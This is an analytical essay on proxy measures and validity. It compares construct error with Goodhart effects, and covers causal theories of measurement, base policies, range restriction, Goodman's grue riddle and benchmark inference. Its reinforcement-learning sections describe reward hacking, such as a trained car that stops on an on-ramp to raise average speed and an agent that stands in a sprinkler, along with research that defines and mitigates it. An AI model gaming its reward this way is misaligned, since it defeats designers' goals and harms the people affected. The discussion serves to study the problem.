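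On the causal account, then, correlation in a population is neither sufficient nor necessary for validity. Suppose another school gives its better readers a harder test, so that everybody scores about 60%. The scores no longer correlate with reading ability, but each pupil's score still depends on it, and comparing pupils who took the same test would show this. Or suppose a museum keeps a vault at exactly 18°C. Because the temperature never varies, its correlation with a thermometer's readings can't be calculated, but the thermometer still measures it and would show a change if the heating failed. A causal claim is about what would happen to the score if the attribute changed, and a correlation can't test that in a population where the attribute stays the same or something hides its effect.

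Shoe size fails the psychometric condition of measurement invariance, even among children. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of an attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write this as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the score, ξ is the attribute, g is a group and F is the cumulative distribution. In the town above, 12-year-olds and 8-year-olds who read equally well have feet that differ by 4 centimeters on average, so shoe size violates the condition at the same school where it correlates with reading at 0.75. A test that violates the condition might still measure the right attribute, but with a bias against some group.

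### Too narrow and too broad

Shoe size is related to reading only through age. Most flawed tests measure some of what they should. Messick called the two ways of falling short construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A test underrepresents its construct if it leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as a reading test would if it had pupils pronounce words but never asked what a passage meant. It has construct-irrelevant variance if scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a reading test in very small print partly measures eyesight. Irrelevant factors can also make a test too easy, for instance when the longest answer in a multiple-choice test is usually right and some pupils have noticed.

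The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a set of seventeen questions widely used in research, has this problem. Some of its questions are about sleep, because depression causes insomnia, but other things affect sleep too. Larroulet Philippi, following the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, points out that a drug that improved patients' sleep but not their depression could lower their scores and be mistaken for an antidepressant. The test of the drug would give the wrong result even though depression causally affects the score, as Borsboom and colleagues require.

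Neither of Messick's problems necessarily shows up in a correlation. If the pupils who pronounce words well also understand what they read, a pronunciation test will agree with a fuller test of reading. The tests stop agreeing when pupils have one skill without the other, which can happen when teachers drill pronunciation because the test rewards it. A construct error present from the start can therefore cause a proxy to fail later under optimization pressure. Leaving something out doesn't always do harm, though, as with the cleaning robot's reward that ignored only the kitchen.

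### Four combinations

Whether a proxy tracks its target over the ordinary range is a separate question from whether it measures the intended attribute, and every combination of answers is possible. A mercury thermometer stops working at about −39°C, when the mercury freezes. Winters at a research station on the Antarctic plateau are usually colder than that, so a mercury thermometer is useless there in ordinary winter weather.

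| | Measures the intended attribute | Measures a different attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracks the target over the ordinary range** | Mercury thermometer in normal weather | Shoe size as a proxy for reading, among children |
| **Does not track the target over the ordinary range** | Mercury thermometer in an Antarctic winter | Shoe size as a proxy for reading, among adults |

A proxy that was "never valid" belongs in the bottom row, and one with construct error belongs in the right-hand column. Only shoe size among adults is in both. The Antarctic station's thermometer never worked there, but it was still built to measure temperature. The head teacher's proxy, shoe size, agreed with reading for years even though it only measured feet. Failure from the first day is therefore not in itself evidence of construct error, and a good record doesn't rule it out.

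The frozen thermometer doesn't fit neatly in its cell. Borsboom and colleagues require variations in temperature to cause variations in the reading, and at −50°C they don't. A strict reader could say that the thermometer measures nothing in an Antarctic winter. It still wouldn't belong in the right-hand column, because no other attribute causes the reading to vary instead.

A more serious difficulty, which Larroulet Philippi observes, is that the causal condition excludes indirect measures, which many researchers call proxies. Height can help predict basketball ability, for example, but ability doesn't make people tall. If every measure that fails the condition has construct error, then most proxies have it, and the category no longer separates good proxies from bad ones. Defenders of the separate-category view need to say that construct error also requires a claim about what is being measured.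 A scout who knowingly uses height only as a predictor of ability then makes no construct error, while one who reports heights as measurements of ability does. This restriction is sensible, but it makes construct error depend partly on how people interpret a number, as it did in Messick's account.

The four types of Goodhart effect all start from a relationship between proxy and target, so they apply only to the top row. Causal Goodhart covers shoe size among children. Buying a child larger shoes would raise the proxy without improving the child's reading. This problem doesn't arise if people only select on the proxy and don't change it, so someone who needed a good reader and picked the pupil with the largest shoes would usually do better than chance.

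Causal Goodhart and construct error are still different. A thermometer measures the right attribute in normal weather, but a tenant could hold a match under it without warming the room. The head teacher who judged the lessons by shoe size made a construct error, but nobody was trying to raise the pupils' shoe size. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimization to cause the collapse, so it excludes the head teacher's mistake even though shoe size is in the top row.

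### The arguments from definition and from cause

The shortest argument for a separate category is the one about the basketball quiz. A Goodhart effect is the breakdown of a relationship between a proxy and its target, so if the proxy never tracked the target, its failure isn't a Goodhart effect.

The argument is valid, but it separates only the rows of the table, not the columns. The thermometer in Antarctica also never had a relationship that could collapse, yet it has no construct error. A defender of the range-relative view can accept the conclusion too, because they hold only that both failures consist of using a proxy outside its tracking range. Defining a word can't show that two failures are fundamentally different. If "melting" means ice turning into water, then a puddle that was never ice has not melted, but its water might be the same as water from melted ice.

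A better argument is that the two kinds of failure have different causes, because only one of them depends on someone optimizing the proxy. Sales of wedding rings would have gone on predicting births without the government's restriction, but shoe size would be a useless test of adults' reading even if nobody had ever thought of rewarding it. A difference in cause is a common reason for putting two things in different categories, as doctors do with diseases that share a symptom.

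The question depends on what would have happened without optimization, which people can disagree about. It also gives the wrong answer for the frozen thermometer, which measures the right attribute but fails without any optimization. A more exact question is what would have to change for the proxy to work. The thermometer would work in a milder place. The head teacher who wants to know whether the lessons helped would do no better with other pupils, a larger sample or a different mix of ages, because lessons don't lengthen anyone's feet. Only measuring something else would help. The argument that the two failures need different repairs starts from this contrast.

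A defender of the range-relative view can correctly point out that, at a school with pupils of many ages, shoe size is a fair guide to who reads better. So construct error shows up only relative to a question. Even at that school, there is no range over which shoe size can be used to tell whether teaching improved the pupils' reading.

### The argument about sugar

Readers of Garrabrant's taxonomy had the same disagreement over an example he gave of extremal Goodhart. He wrote that humans evolved to like sugar because, in their ancestors' environment, it went along with nutrition and survival. People then became good at getting sugar, ate far too much of it and grew less healthy.

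One reader thought sugar was the wrong example. A taste for sugar was a way of getting calories, the reader argued, and calories did help people survive, so packaged cakes would have done our ancestors good. On this account, nobody has hacked the signal. Evolution left people with a preference that has no upper limit, although beyond some point more sugar does harm. The reader wanted to distinguish proxies that people can hack from accurate proxies combined with a wrong model of what is good for them. The reader suggested using the bright color of fruit instead, which was a sign of vitamins until growers bred fruit for its color.

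Garrabrant replied that the example worked precisely because sugar benefited our ancestors, since people had learned that sugar is good from an environment with little of it. The next objection was that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data isn't Goodhart's law, and that the term should be kept for cases where the proxy or the target stays within its familiar range and the two still diverge. Artificial sweeteners are such a case, because they taste like sugar but have almost no calories. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between past data and present conditions is a Goodhart effect. But if conditions differ because people optimizing for the proxy have made it large, then optimization caused the failure.

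Part of this is a disagreement about the target. Garrabrant was treating sugar as a proxy for what is good for a person, while his critics were thinking of calories. More sugar always means more calories, so sugar has never failed as a proxy for calories. As a proxy for health, it is like training hours, which help up to a point and then do harm. Whether sugar is a bad proxy therefore depends on the target.

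Sweeteners are harder for the range-relative view to explain. A diet drink has an ordinary sweetness that people have tasted many times, so the proxy is still within its familiar range. The tongue responds to certain molecules, most of which used to come with calories. It never measured calories, even in someone who had only ever eaten fruit. A defender of the range-relative view could describe a state by the food's chemistry as well as its taste, which would put diet drinks outside the old range. That description is accurate, but only someone who already knew what the tongue responds to would have thought to include the chemistry.

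### Metrics without a causal link

Manheim, who developed the taxonomy with Garrabrant, later gave validity a larger role. The 2020 draft of *Building less-flawed metrics* cites Borsboom and colleagues for the claim that validity requires a causal relationship. Manheim writes that a metric without one is invalid and that using it can be "pernicious". In his example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask more questions, including some that interfere with learning.

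The 2023 version of *Building less-flawed metrics* keeps the claim but says that the causal relationship must hold "in the domain of interest". A supporter of the range-relative view could accept the claim in that form. The paper also lists measures that don't align well with the goal separately from formerly useful measures that have lost their validity, as a supporter of the separate-category view would.

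Manheim's causal requirement differs slightly from that of Borsboom and colleagues, who want the target to cause the proxy so that the proxy carries information about it. Someone who attaches a reward to a metric needs an effect in the other direction, so that whatever people do to raise the metric also improves the target. A thermometer measures a room's temperature very well, but warming the thermometer doesn't heat the room. Practice is a reasonable thing to reward in a musician, even though hours of practice are only a rough measure of skill. A proxy that measures the right thing can therefore still make a bad incentive, so a failed incentive doesn't by itself show that the proxy measured the wrong thing.

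Causal diagrams help distinguish the ways a proxy can relate to its target. A proxy can be an effect of the target, as a thermometer reading is an effect of temperature. It can be a cause of the target, as height is a cause of basketball ability. It can share a cause with the target, as children's shoe size and reading ability both depend on age. Or it can have no causal connection to the target, like a house number. Only the first meets Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, but any of the first three can produce a high correlation, and even an unconnected proxy can correlate with its target by chance in a small sample.

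Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, use diagrams of this kind and call the choice of a bad proxy "mistargeting". They use the term for two different situations. In the first, people are mistaken about what they want, like someone who pursues money and then realizes that they also wanted the free time to enjoy it. In the second, people know that the proxy is imperfect but use it because it is easier, like a designer who trains a system to avoid all errors equally, although some errors matter more.

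The term "mistargeting" gives the choice of a bad proxy its own name, as the separate-category view calls for. But these writers treat it as one cause of Goodhart problems, not as a rival to Goodhart's law. It is also broader than construct error. The designer who knowingly uses a simpler approximation has no false belief about what the proxy measures, and the person who wanted free time but pursued money may have counted the money perfectly and still chosen the wrong target.

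### Causes have ranges too

Defenders of the range-relative view have a good reply, which is that causal relations also hold only over a range. Larroulet Philippi makes the point with the mercury thermometer, whose reading responds to temperature only above mercury's freezing point. If a valid measure had to respond to its attribute in every circumstance, the thermometer and nearly every other instrument would be invalid. Social scientists already assume limits of this kind. Until someone has checked, they treat it as an open question whether a self-esteem scale that works in France also works in Chile, even in a good translation. "Measures temperature" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "valid", because both leave out the range.

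The theory of causation that Eronen uses also supports the reply. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if and only if Y, or its probability distribution, would change under some intervention on X that affects Y only through X. One such intervention is enough, so we can learn little from a causal claim alone about which changes in X would make a difference. Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it still holds under interventions, and he allows it to be invariant over some interventions and not others. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to deform the metal, and the proportional relationship is causal within those limits.

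The reply succeeds completely for the thermometer. The thermometer fails in Antarctica because conditions there are outside its range, whether that range is defined as the conditions where the reading agrees with the temperature or those where temperature drives the reading. The two cells in the left-hand column differ only in the weather.

The thermometer measures temperature over a limited range, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability over any range. The interventionist condition requires only one intervention on reading ability that changes shoe size, and there is none. Reading lessons, glasses and a head injury that destroyed the ability to read would all leave shoe size unchanged. Someone could insist that an empty range is still a range, but that would make the claim that a proxy is valid "only over a range" trivial, as does applying it to Fahrenheit, where the range contains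 every state.

A proxy can measure the right thing even if it agrees with the target in no state. The negative of the target, for example, depends only on the target but has the wrong sign. Shoe size agrees with reading ability across a whole school, but improving a child's reading doesn't change their shoe size. For construct error, the relevant range is therefore the set of interventions on the target to which the proxy responds, rather than the set of states where the two agree.

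If the ranges in the range-relative view are populations, such as the pupils of a school or the adults of a town, the view is incomplete, because two proxies can agree with the target equally well over the same population and still measure different things. If the ranges include every intervention on the target, the view leaves nothing out, because on Woodward's account the facts about what would change under interventions are the causal facts. But it then no longer competes with the causal account, because it includes the same distinction between measuring reading and measuring feet, expressed as a difference between two patterns of ranges.

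The causal account also has a problem, because it is unclear how much causation validity requires. If any effect of the attribute on the score is enough, some absurd measures are valid. Larroulet Philippi supposes that intelligence slightly raises people's incomes and that higher incomes lead to more vacations. A survey of vacations would then be a valid measure of intelligence. But if the score must respond to every change in the attribute and to nothing else, no intelligence test is valid, because any test has a limited number of questions and a pupil's mood affects the answers.

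Borsboom and colleagues distinguish whether a test is valid from how good it is, so they can answer that the vacation survey is valid but bad. Larroulet Philippi doubts that the distinction is worth having. People use "valid" to approve of a test, and under this distinction, critics who think a test is biased would have to start by agreeing that it is valid. He also thinks that validity can't be set at any fixed amount of causal influence between the extremes, because some purposes demand more than others. The depression scale may be good enough to tell which of two regions has more depression but not to test a drug that affects sleep.

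His objection makes the right-hand column of the table a matter of degree, at least for tests whose scores also reflect attributes other than the intended one. The entry for shoe size doesn't change, since reading has no influence on it. The objection doesn't restore the range-relative view either. The researcher who compares regions and the one who tests the drug could give the same seventeen questions to people with the same severity of depression. Whether the scale suits each researcher depends on what else affects the scores and what conclusion that researcher wants to draw.

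## Is the starting range given or chosen?

The two scouts disagree about whether the basketball quiz was valid at first because one started with people in the school and the other with people in the stands. If one of those groups is the quiz's ordinary range no matter who checks it, the scout who started with the other group looked in the wrong place, but if each scout may choose the range, neither scout looked in the wrong place.

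Restating the range-relative view in terms of tracking ranges doesn't avoid the problem, because a person who is free to choose the ordinary range can still switch between saying that a proxy "broke" and saying that it "never worked". The choice of range affects only this description, not what the proxy measures.

### A starting range inside a definition

Researchers in reinforcement learning have had to face this question because they must define a proxy before they can say that an agent has exploited one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, revised 2025) defines both a proxy and its exploitation relative to a base policy, a reasonable way of behaving from which optimization starts.

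Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and cars from an on-ramp have to merge. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. A designer might reasonably use average speed as the proxy, because higher speeds go along with better traffic in typical human driving. But when they trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, a car on the ramp stopped and stayed there. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed rose, while the drivers stuck on the ramp waited indefinitely.

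To state the definitions, let R(s, a) be the true reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) the proxy reward. A policy π visits some combinations of state and action more often than others. J(π, R) is the average true reward over the combinations that π visits, with later steps counting for less, and J(π, P) is the same average for the proxy. Let β be the base policy, and let σ(P) and σ(R) be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the combinations that β visits. Then P is an r-correlated proxy for R if

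E[ (P − J(β, P)) / σ(P) × (R − J(β, R)) / σ(R) ] = r, with r > 0,

where E is the average over what β visits. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that someone has optimized for P ends up with J(π, R) < J(β, R), which means that it does worse by the true reward than the base policy did. If a policy that maximizes P can do this, the proxy is hackable.

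Laidlaw and colleagues require the correlation because their definition would otherwise cover too much. Training an agent to maximize −R, the negative of the true reward, would lower the true reward, but they think it would be odd to call this reward hacking because −R was never a good proxy. Their definition therefore uses correlation under the base policy to separate proxies that failed under optimization from quantities that were never proxies. They also use the base policy's true reward as the threshold for hacking, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one, and a designer who gets less true reward than that would have done better to keep the base policy.

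No base policy makes −R a proxy for R, because their correlation is −1 over any behavior in which R varies. For most other quantities the choice of base policy can matter, since nearly every proxy agrees with its target over some pairs of states and disagrees over others. The correlation r also only has to be above 0, so 0.01 is enough.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Skalse and colleagues look for any two policies in a set that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare the optimized policy with only one other, the base policy. The cleaning robot example shows how much can depend on that one policy. Suppose the robot can clean all three rooms but earns its reward only for the attic, and the base policy is a human cleaner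 who cleans each room independently with probability 1/2. For this cleaner, cleaning the attic correlates with the number of clean rooms at 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the reward is a proxy. The cleaner cleans 1.5 rooms on average, while a robot that cleans only the attic cleans 1, so the proxy is hackable.

Suppose the cleaner is lazier and cleans each room with probability 1/4. The correlation is still 0.58, but the cleaner now averages 0.75 rooms, while a robot that always cleans the attic cleans at least one. The same reward for the same robot is therefore no longer hackable. But under Skalse and colleagues' definition, it is hackable with either cleaner, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning both of the other rooms.

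### Who chooses the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the base policy isn't arbitrary. They say that designers who write a reward by hand usually imagine some distribution of behavior and look for a reward that captures their goal over it. When a system learns the reward from human ratings, the natural base policy is the model whose behavior people rated. In both cases, whoever made the proxy settled the range before anyone checked it, so a checker who accepts this argument has no range to choose.

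In their experiments, though, the researchers had to build the base policies themselves, and they did so in several ways.

| Task | Proxy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Average speed | A policy trained to imitate a standard model of human driving |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first, where the true reward measures the patient's health | A policy trained to imitate an existing automatic controller |
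| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | A policy trained to imitate a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used |
| Language model answers | Score from a small model of human preferences | A language model trained on example answers |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy grid | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered | A policy trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action |

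The traffic policy is meant to represent the ordinary range, since it approximates how people drive when nobody is maximizing average speed. The language model's range is closer to a checked one if people rated its answers to make the proxy. The tomato policy represents neither. The researchers trained it on the true reward, which designers don't have in real cases, and then chose how many random actions to add to leave room for improvement. Without random actions, the base policy would be hard to match, so almost any flaw in the proxy would count as hacking. With enough of them, the base policy would do worse than the robot in the sprinkler, which would then count as an improvement.

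A different base policy can reverse the verdict in only two ways. First, it can do worse by the true reward than the optimized policy does, as the lazier cleaner did. Second, it can make the correlation between the quantity and the true reward zero or negative, so that the quantity is no longer a proxy and nothing can count as hacking it. For example, suppose that under the base policy for traffic, drivers already wait on the ramps for very long gaps. Higher speeds might then go along with longer commutes, in which case average speed would not be a proxy.

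How easily the choice of base policy can change the verdict varies a lot. In the traffic experiment, the cars trained on average speed had a true reward about 25 times as negative as the base policy's, so any base policy that resembles human driving would give the same verdict on the threshold. An environment also limits the choice. Someone picking examples by hand can combine any two states in any proportions, but a base policy cannot, because a car has to reach the highway before it can drive on it.

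A narrower base policy makes the correlation easier to achieve, because the correlation only has to hold over what the policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage, since real proxies often go badly wrong in unusual states and people still reasonably call them proxies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well against the worst true reward that is consistent with the proxy and the correlation. They show that this worst reward can be arbitrarily bad for combinations of state and action that the base policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there. A designer with a very cautious base policy therefore learns very little about the proxy from knowing that it is correlated with the true reward.

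### The same proxy from three starting points

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the starting point alone determines whether optimizing a proxy does harm. Suppose people care about two things, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The true value of a state is x + y. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. Beauty is hard to measure, so people use x alone as the proxy.

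The proxy is highest when y is 0 and all the resources go to x. Then 2ʸ is 1, which leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x is the base-2 logarithm of 19, or about 4.25, and the true value is also about 4.25. Everyone who maximizes the proxy ends up at this point, which is worse for people who started at (3, 3), where the true value is 6, and slightly better for people who started at (2, 2), where it is 4.

Neth doesn't assume any particular route between start and finish, but suppose people raise x and leave y alone until the resources run out, and only then start to give up y. From (2, 2), x rises to 4, where 2ˣ is 16 and 2ʸ is 4, and the true value reaches 6 before it falls. From (3, 3), x rises until 2ˣ is 12, and the true value reaches about 6.58 before it falls. At (4, 2) the resources are already used up, so raising x requires lowering y, and the true value falls at once.

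| Starting point | True value at the start | Highest true value on the way | True value when x is as high as possible | Likely report on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | It helped, then lost most of the gain |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | It worked, then broke |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 6 | 4.25 | It was never valid |

The true value is the same function of x and y in every row, and the proxy is always x. This seems to strongly support the range-relative view, especially because the route from (2, 2) passes through (4, 2). An observer who arrives when people have reached (4, 2) will see the proxy fail from the first day, while one who was there from the beginning will have seen it work for the same people.

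But the observers don't choose the starting points. People are already at (2, 2) or (3, 3), and a verdict relative to a starting point can still be right or wrong once that point is fixed. The late observer has also made an identifiable mistake by treating (4, 2) as part of the ordinary range, when it occurred only because people had been optimizing the proxy.

This reply works only if there was a time before the optimization. For many proxies there wasn't, or nobody recorded it. Students have presumably studied for exams as long as exams have existed, so it is hard to say what scores would look like if nobody tried to raise them. For such proxies, anyone describing what happened "at first" has to choose a date, and a different date may change the answer.

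Neth starts from the status quo, and one of his conditions for proxy failure, Actual Balance, refers to it. Actual Balance holds if the proxy leaves out some feature that is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. When it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. It holds if the status quo is (3, 3), because no state with y at 0 has a true value above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

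Comparing the outcome with the best possible state would avoid the need for a starting point. Here, x and y are both about 3.32 in the best state, and its true value is about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy leads to a true value about 2.4 lower, wherever people start. But this comparison can't distinguish a proxy that did harm from one that did less good than it might have, and it would count the people who started at (2, 2) as having failed even though they gained. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the same objection to measuring AI systems against the best possible performance.

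Their alternative is to compare an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. An agent that makes things worse than that has done harm, though not necessarily a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase also makes things worse. This is probably the best candidate for a starting point that nobody picks to suit the answer. People still have to estimate it, because it includes whatever everybody else would have gone on doing, and it changes with the date of deployment. An agent that replaces a badly run system would only have to do as well as that system to avoid counting as harmful.

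### Correlation depends on who is in the range

People who agree on the starting range can still get a misleading answer if they use the wrong statistic. Suppose a proxy and its target are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.6. The average target value then rises by 0.6 for every extra point on the proxy, which is the regression slope. The target also varies around that average for other reasons, with a variance of 0.64.

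Now somebody selects the top 10% by proxy score, which reduces the proxy's variance from 1 to about 0.169. The slope is still 0.6, and the variance from other causes is still 0.64, because selecting on the proxy affects neither. The target's variance is therefore 0.36 × 0.169 + 0.64, or about 0.70, and its correlation with the proxy is 0.6 × √0.169 / √0.70, or about 0.29.

The correlation has halved although the relationship has not changed. Statisticians call this range restriction. It makes the proxy less useful for choosing between two people. The person with the higher proxy score also has the higher target value about 70% of the time among everyone, but about 59% of the time among the top 10%. Still, an analyst who reports that the proxy "worked at 0.6 and collapsed to 0.29 under selection" has mistaken the effect of studying a narrower group for a broken proxy. If the correlation alone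 measured the relationship, Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect would be far too easy to satisfy.

The slope stays the same only because the selection was on the proxy. Selecting the top 10% by the target would also lower the correlation to about 0.29, but it would lower the slope too.

| | Everyone | Top 10% by proxy | Top 10% by target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
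| Slope of the target on the proxy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Professional basketball players are closer to the last column, because teams choose them mostly for how well they play. A study of professionals could therefore find that an extra inch of height goes with very little extra ability, even though height matters as much for them as it does in the town.

Someone who claims that a proxy tracks its target over a range should report the slope and the scatter around it over that range, and explain how people got into the range. The correlation measures only how well the proxy sorts the particular population in that range, so any report of it should describe that population.

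One slope for the whole range isn't enough if the relationship is curved. Among players who train for 0 to 8 hours, spread evenly, the best-fitting line for the coach's formula rises by 2 points of fitness per hour, but it rises by 5 among those who train up to 5 hours and falls by 3 among those who train between 5 and 8. Selecting on the proxy never changes the slope of a straight-line relationship, so a slope that changes sign between two groups chosen by training hours is good evidence that hours have left their tracking range, whereas a falling correlation alone is not.

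Laidlaw and colleagues define r as the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. If that policy keeps the proxy within a narrow band, r will be lower than it would be for a more varied policy, even if the rewards are related in the same way. This doesn't change the sign of r, because a correlation and its slope always have the same sign, but their method for restraining an agent depends on the size of r. Liu and colleagues note that people can estimate r only approximately and that there is no principled method for choosing the best value. They tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy did best in the worst case, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

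### Hand-picked ranges

If any range will do, a coin flip is a valid proxy for basketball ability. Someone only has to pick two players, a better one who flipped heads and a worse one who flipped tails. Over that range, the coin's correlation with ability is exactly +1. An opponent of the range-relative view can fairly say that a notion of validity that includes coin flips is worthless.

Suppose ten players of different abilities each toss a coin, and heads is taken as a sign of greater ability. The coin appears valid over any pair in which the better player got heads and the worse player got tails. Such a pair is missing only if all ten coins landed the same way or every player who got heads is worse than every player who got tails. This happens in 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of heads and tails. Someone who picks the range after seeing the results can therefore make the coin appear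 valid about 99% of the time.

The obvious reply is to make the checker declare the range before seeing the results. If the checker names two players before the toss, the coin ranks them correctly only one time in four. If the checker declares all ten players, the coin separates them without a mistake in 9 of the 1,024 patterns, or less than 1% of the time. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for a similar reason. Reynolds and the OECD also ask for a commitment about the range. Reynolds asks evaluators to state where they expect a relation to recur, and the OECD requires models of toxicity to have a defined domain.

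Declaring the range isn't enough, however. If ten checkers each name a different pair of players and toss new coins, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 94%, and if only the successful ones publish, readers will see only perfect results. A checker may also know the answer beforehand. A company that sells the basketball quiz, and knows that in a certain school only team members have read the rules, could honestly declare that school as its range and get an excellent correlation.

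The company's range is wrong because its customers will use the quiz somewhere else. The declared range has to come from the use, so it should consist of the people somebody will use the proxy to make decisions about, in roughly the proportions in which they will turn up. For a scout who recruits in the stands, this range is the crowd, and a check in the school is irrelevant however early the scout announced it. Kane's procedure of writing out the inferences from a score to a decision leads to a similar requirement.

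This rule largely settles whether the range is given or chosen. People choose what to use a proxy for, and that use fixes the range. The scout in the stands can't improve the quiz by checking it on different people. The scout could decide to recruit only from the school, which would make the quiz a valid proxy for that scout's purposes, but this changes what the scout does and has drawbacks, such as missing every good player in the crowd. The coin flip fails for any scout who has to choose among more than a handful of players.

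The range over which a proxy must be checked depends on its use. Before central banks targeted the quantity of money, it tracked nominal incomes well, and someone who wanted only to forecast incomes under the same policies had checked the right range. A bank that wanted to control inflation needed to know how money and incomes moved in years when banks were targeting money, and there had been hardly any such years. The measure was valid for forecasting but may never have been valid for control, and saying that it worked and then broke confuses the two uses. On this reading, many famous examples of Goodhart's law are proxies that failed the first time anyone used them for their new purpose. The range-relative view is right that whether a proxy "broke" or was "never valid" depends on which range the speaker has in mind, but it is wrong if it adds that the choice is always up to the speaker.

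People who plan to optimize a proxy ought to declare the reached range, but that range doesn't exist until they start. A small trial can produce some of it. The teacher in Manheim's example could count questions toward the grade in one class for a month, then compare the number of questions with scores on a test that doesn't count. But students may need longer than a month to work out which questions are easiest to ask, and a trial in one class puts less pressure on the proxy than a rule for the whole school. The people who run the trial must still guess how far the full policy will push students beyond the states the trial produced.

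## Can agreement over the checked states show what a proxy measures?

Anyone who uses a proxy has to reason from checked states to unchecked ones. Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle of induction shows how little the checks can establish on their own.

### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far is green. For some future time t, a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that the first emerald dug up after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

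Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words people start with. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to blue things examined before t and to green things otherwise. They would define "green" as applying to things that are grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so their definition of "green" would mention a time.

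The coach's formula has the same problem. Suppose three players train for 1, 2 and 3 hours and have measured fitness of 9, 16 and 21. The formula x(10 − x) fits all three. So does x(10 − x) + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added term is 0 for each of these players. At 4 hours it gives 24 + 6c, which is 24 if c is 0 and 30 if c is 1. Measuring a player who trains for 4 hours would leave only one value of c, but adding any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to that formula gives another that fits all four. However many players the coach checks, infinitely many formulas fit the results.

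Different explanations of what a proxy measures can also fit the same checks. At the school where only team members had read the rules of basketball, every pupil's score was consistent with the quiz measuring either playing ability or knowledge of the rules.

A supporter of the range-relative view can argue from the riddle that if the scores fit both descriptions, the checker has established neither and should report only that the scores agreed with ability among these pupils. A supporter of the separate-category view can reply that the two descriptions make different predictions about spectators, so they can't both be right, and which one is right doesn't depend on what anyone checked. On this view, the riddle shows that construct error can go undetected even when agreement is perfect.

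Even the modest report includes a guess about unchecked cases, as does any claim about a range that is more than a list of the individuals somebody checked. A coach may claim only that more hours mean more fitness "among players who train for 1 to 3 hours", but nobody measured a player who trains for 2.5 hours. If c is 40, that player has a fitness of 3.75, not 18.75. Everyone would reject that formula, but only because of what they know about bodies, since it fits the three measurements perfectly.

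Goodman's own solution, which he called entrenchment, was to prefer words that people have often used successfully to predict new cases, such as "green". This is uncertain guidance for AI. "Legal reasoning" has a long record as a description of people, since someone who can answer exam questions about the law can usually also look up a case, but that record might not carry over to a language model.

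### Benchmark results as bounded projections

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies Goodman's riddle to a benchmark of legal questions. Evaluators could describe a model's success as general legal reasoning, as the ability to answer questions about a supplied text, or as recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions may fit the model's results on every question in the benchmark, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires the model to find current law, compare sources and cite them. Adding more questions written under the same rules may not help evaluators tell which description is correct.

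Reynolds defines a projection as an extension of an interpretation, prediction or explanation from specified observations to unobserved cases. Each projection needs its own warrant, so calling a benchmark "projectible" makes no sense without saying to what. He wants evaluators to report each projection as supported, defeated or unresolved, state its limits, and not combine the results into one score. He asks only that people state the rule they use to extend a result, so that others can inspect it, and doesn't claim to have solved the riddle or to have a single test for good projections.

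He names four common sources of warrant. Evaluators can sample directly from the cases they care about, vary a feature that might change the result, or draw on background knowledge about which differences matter. They can also repeat the study with new question templates, a new family of models or a new site. Only direct sampling checks more states of the kind in question.

This is close to the range-relative view, because every claim comes with a stated range. But Reynolds also writes that "Not every validity problem is a projection problem." His example is a rubric that mis-scores the observed responses. If the basketball scout's answer key gives the wrong number of players on a team, the scores are wrong even for the people who took the quiz. He also sets aside capabilities whose meaning is unclear, which he calls an interpretive problem.

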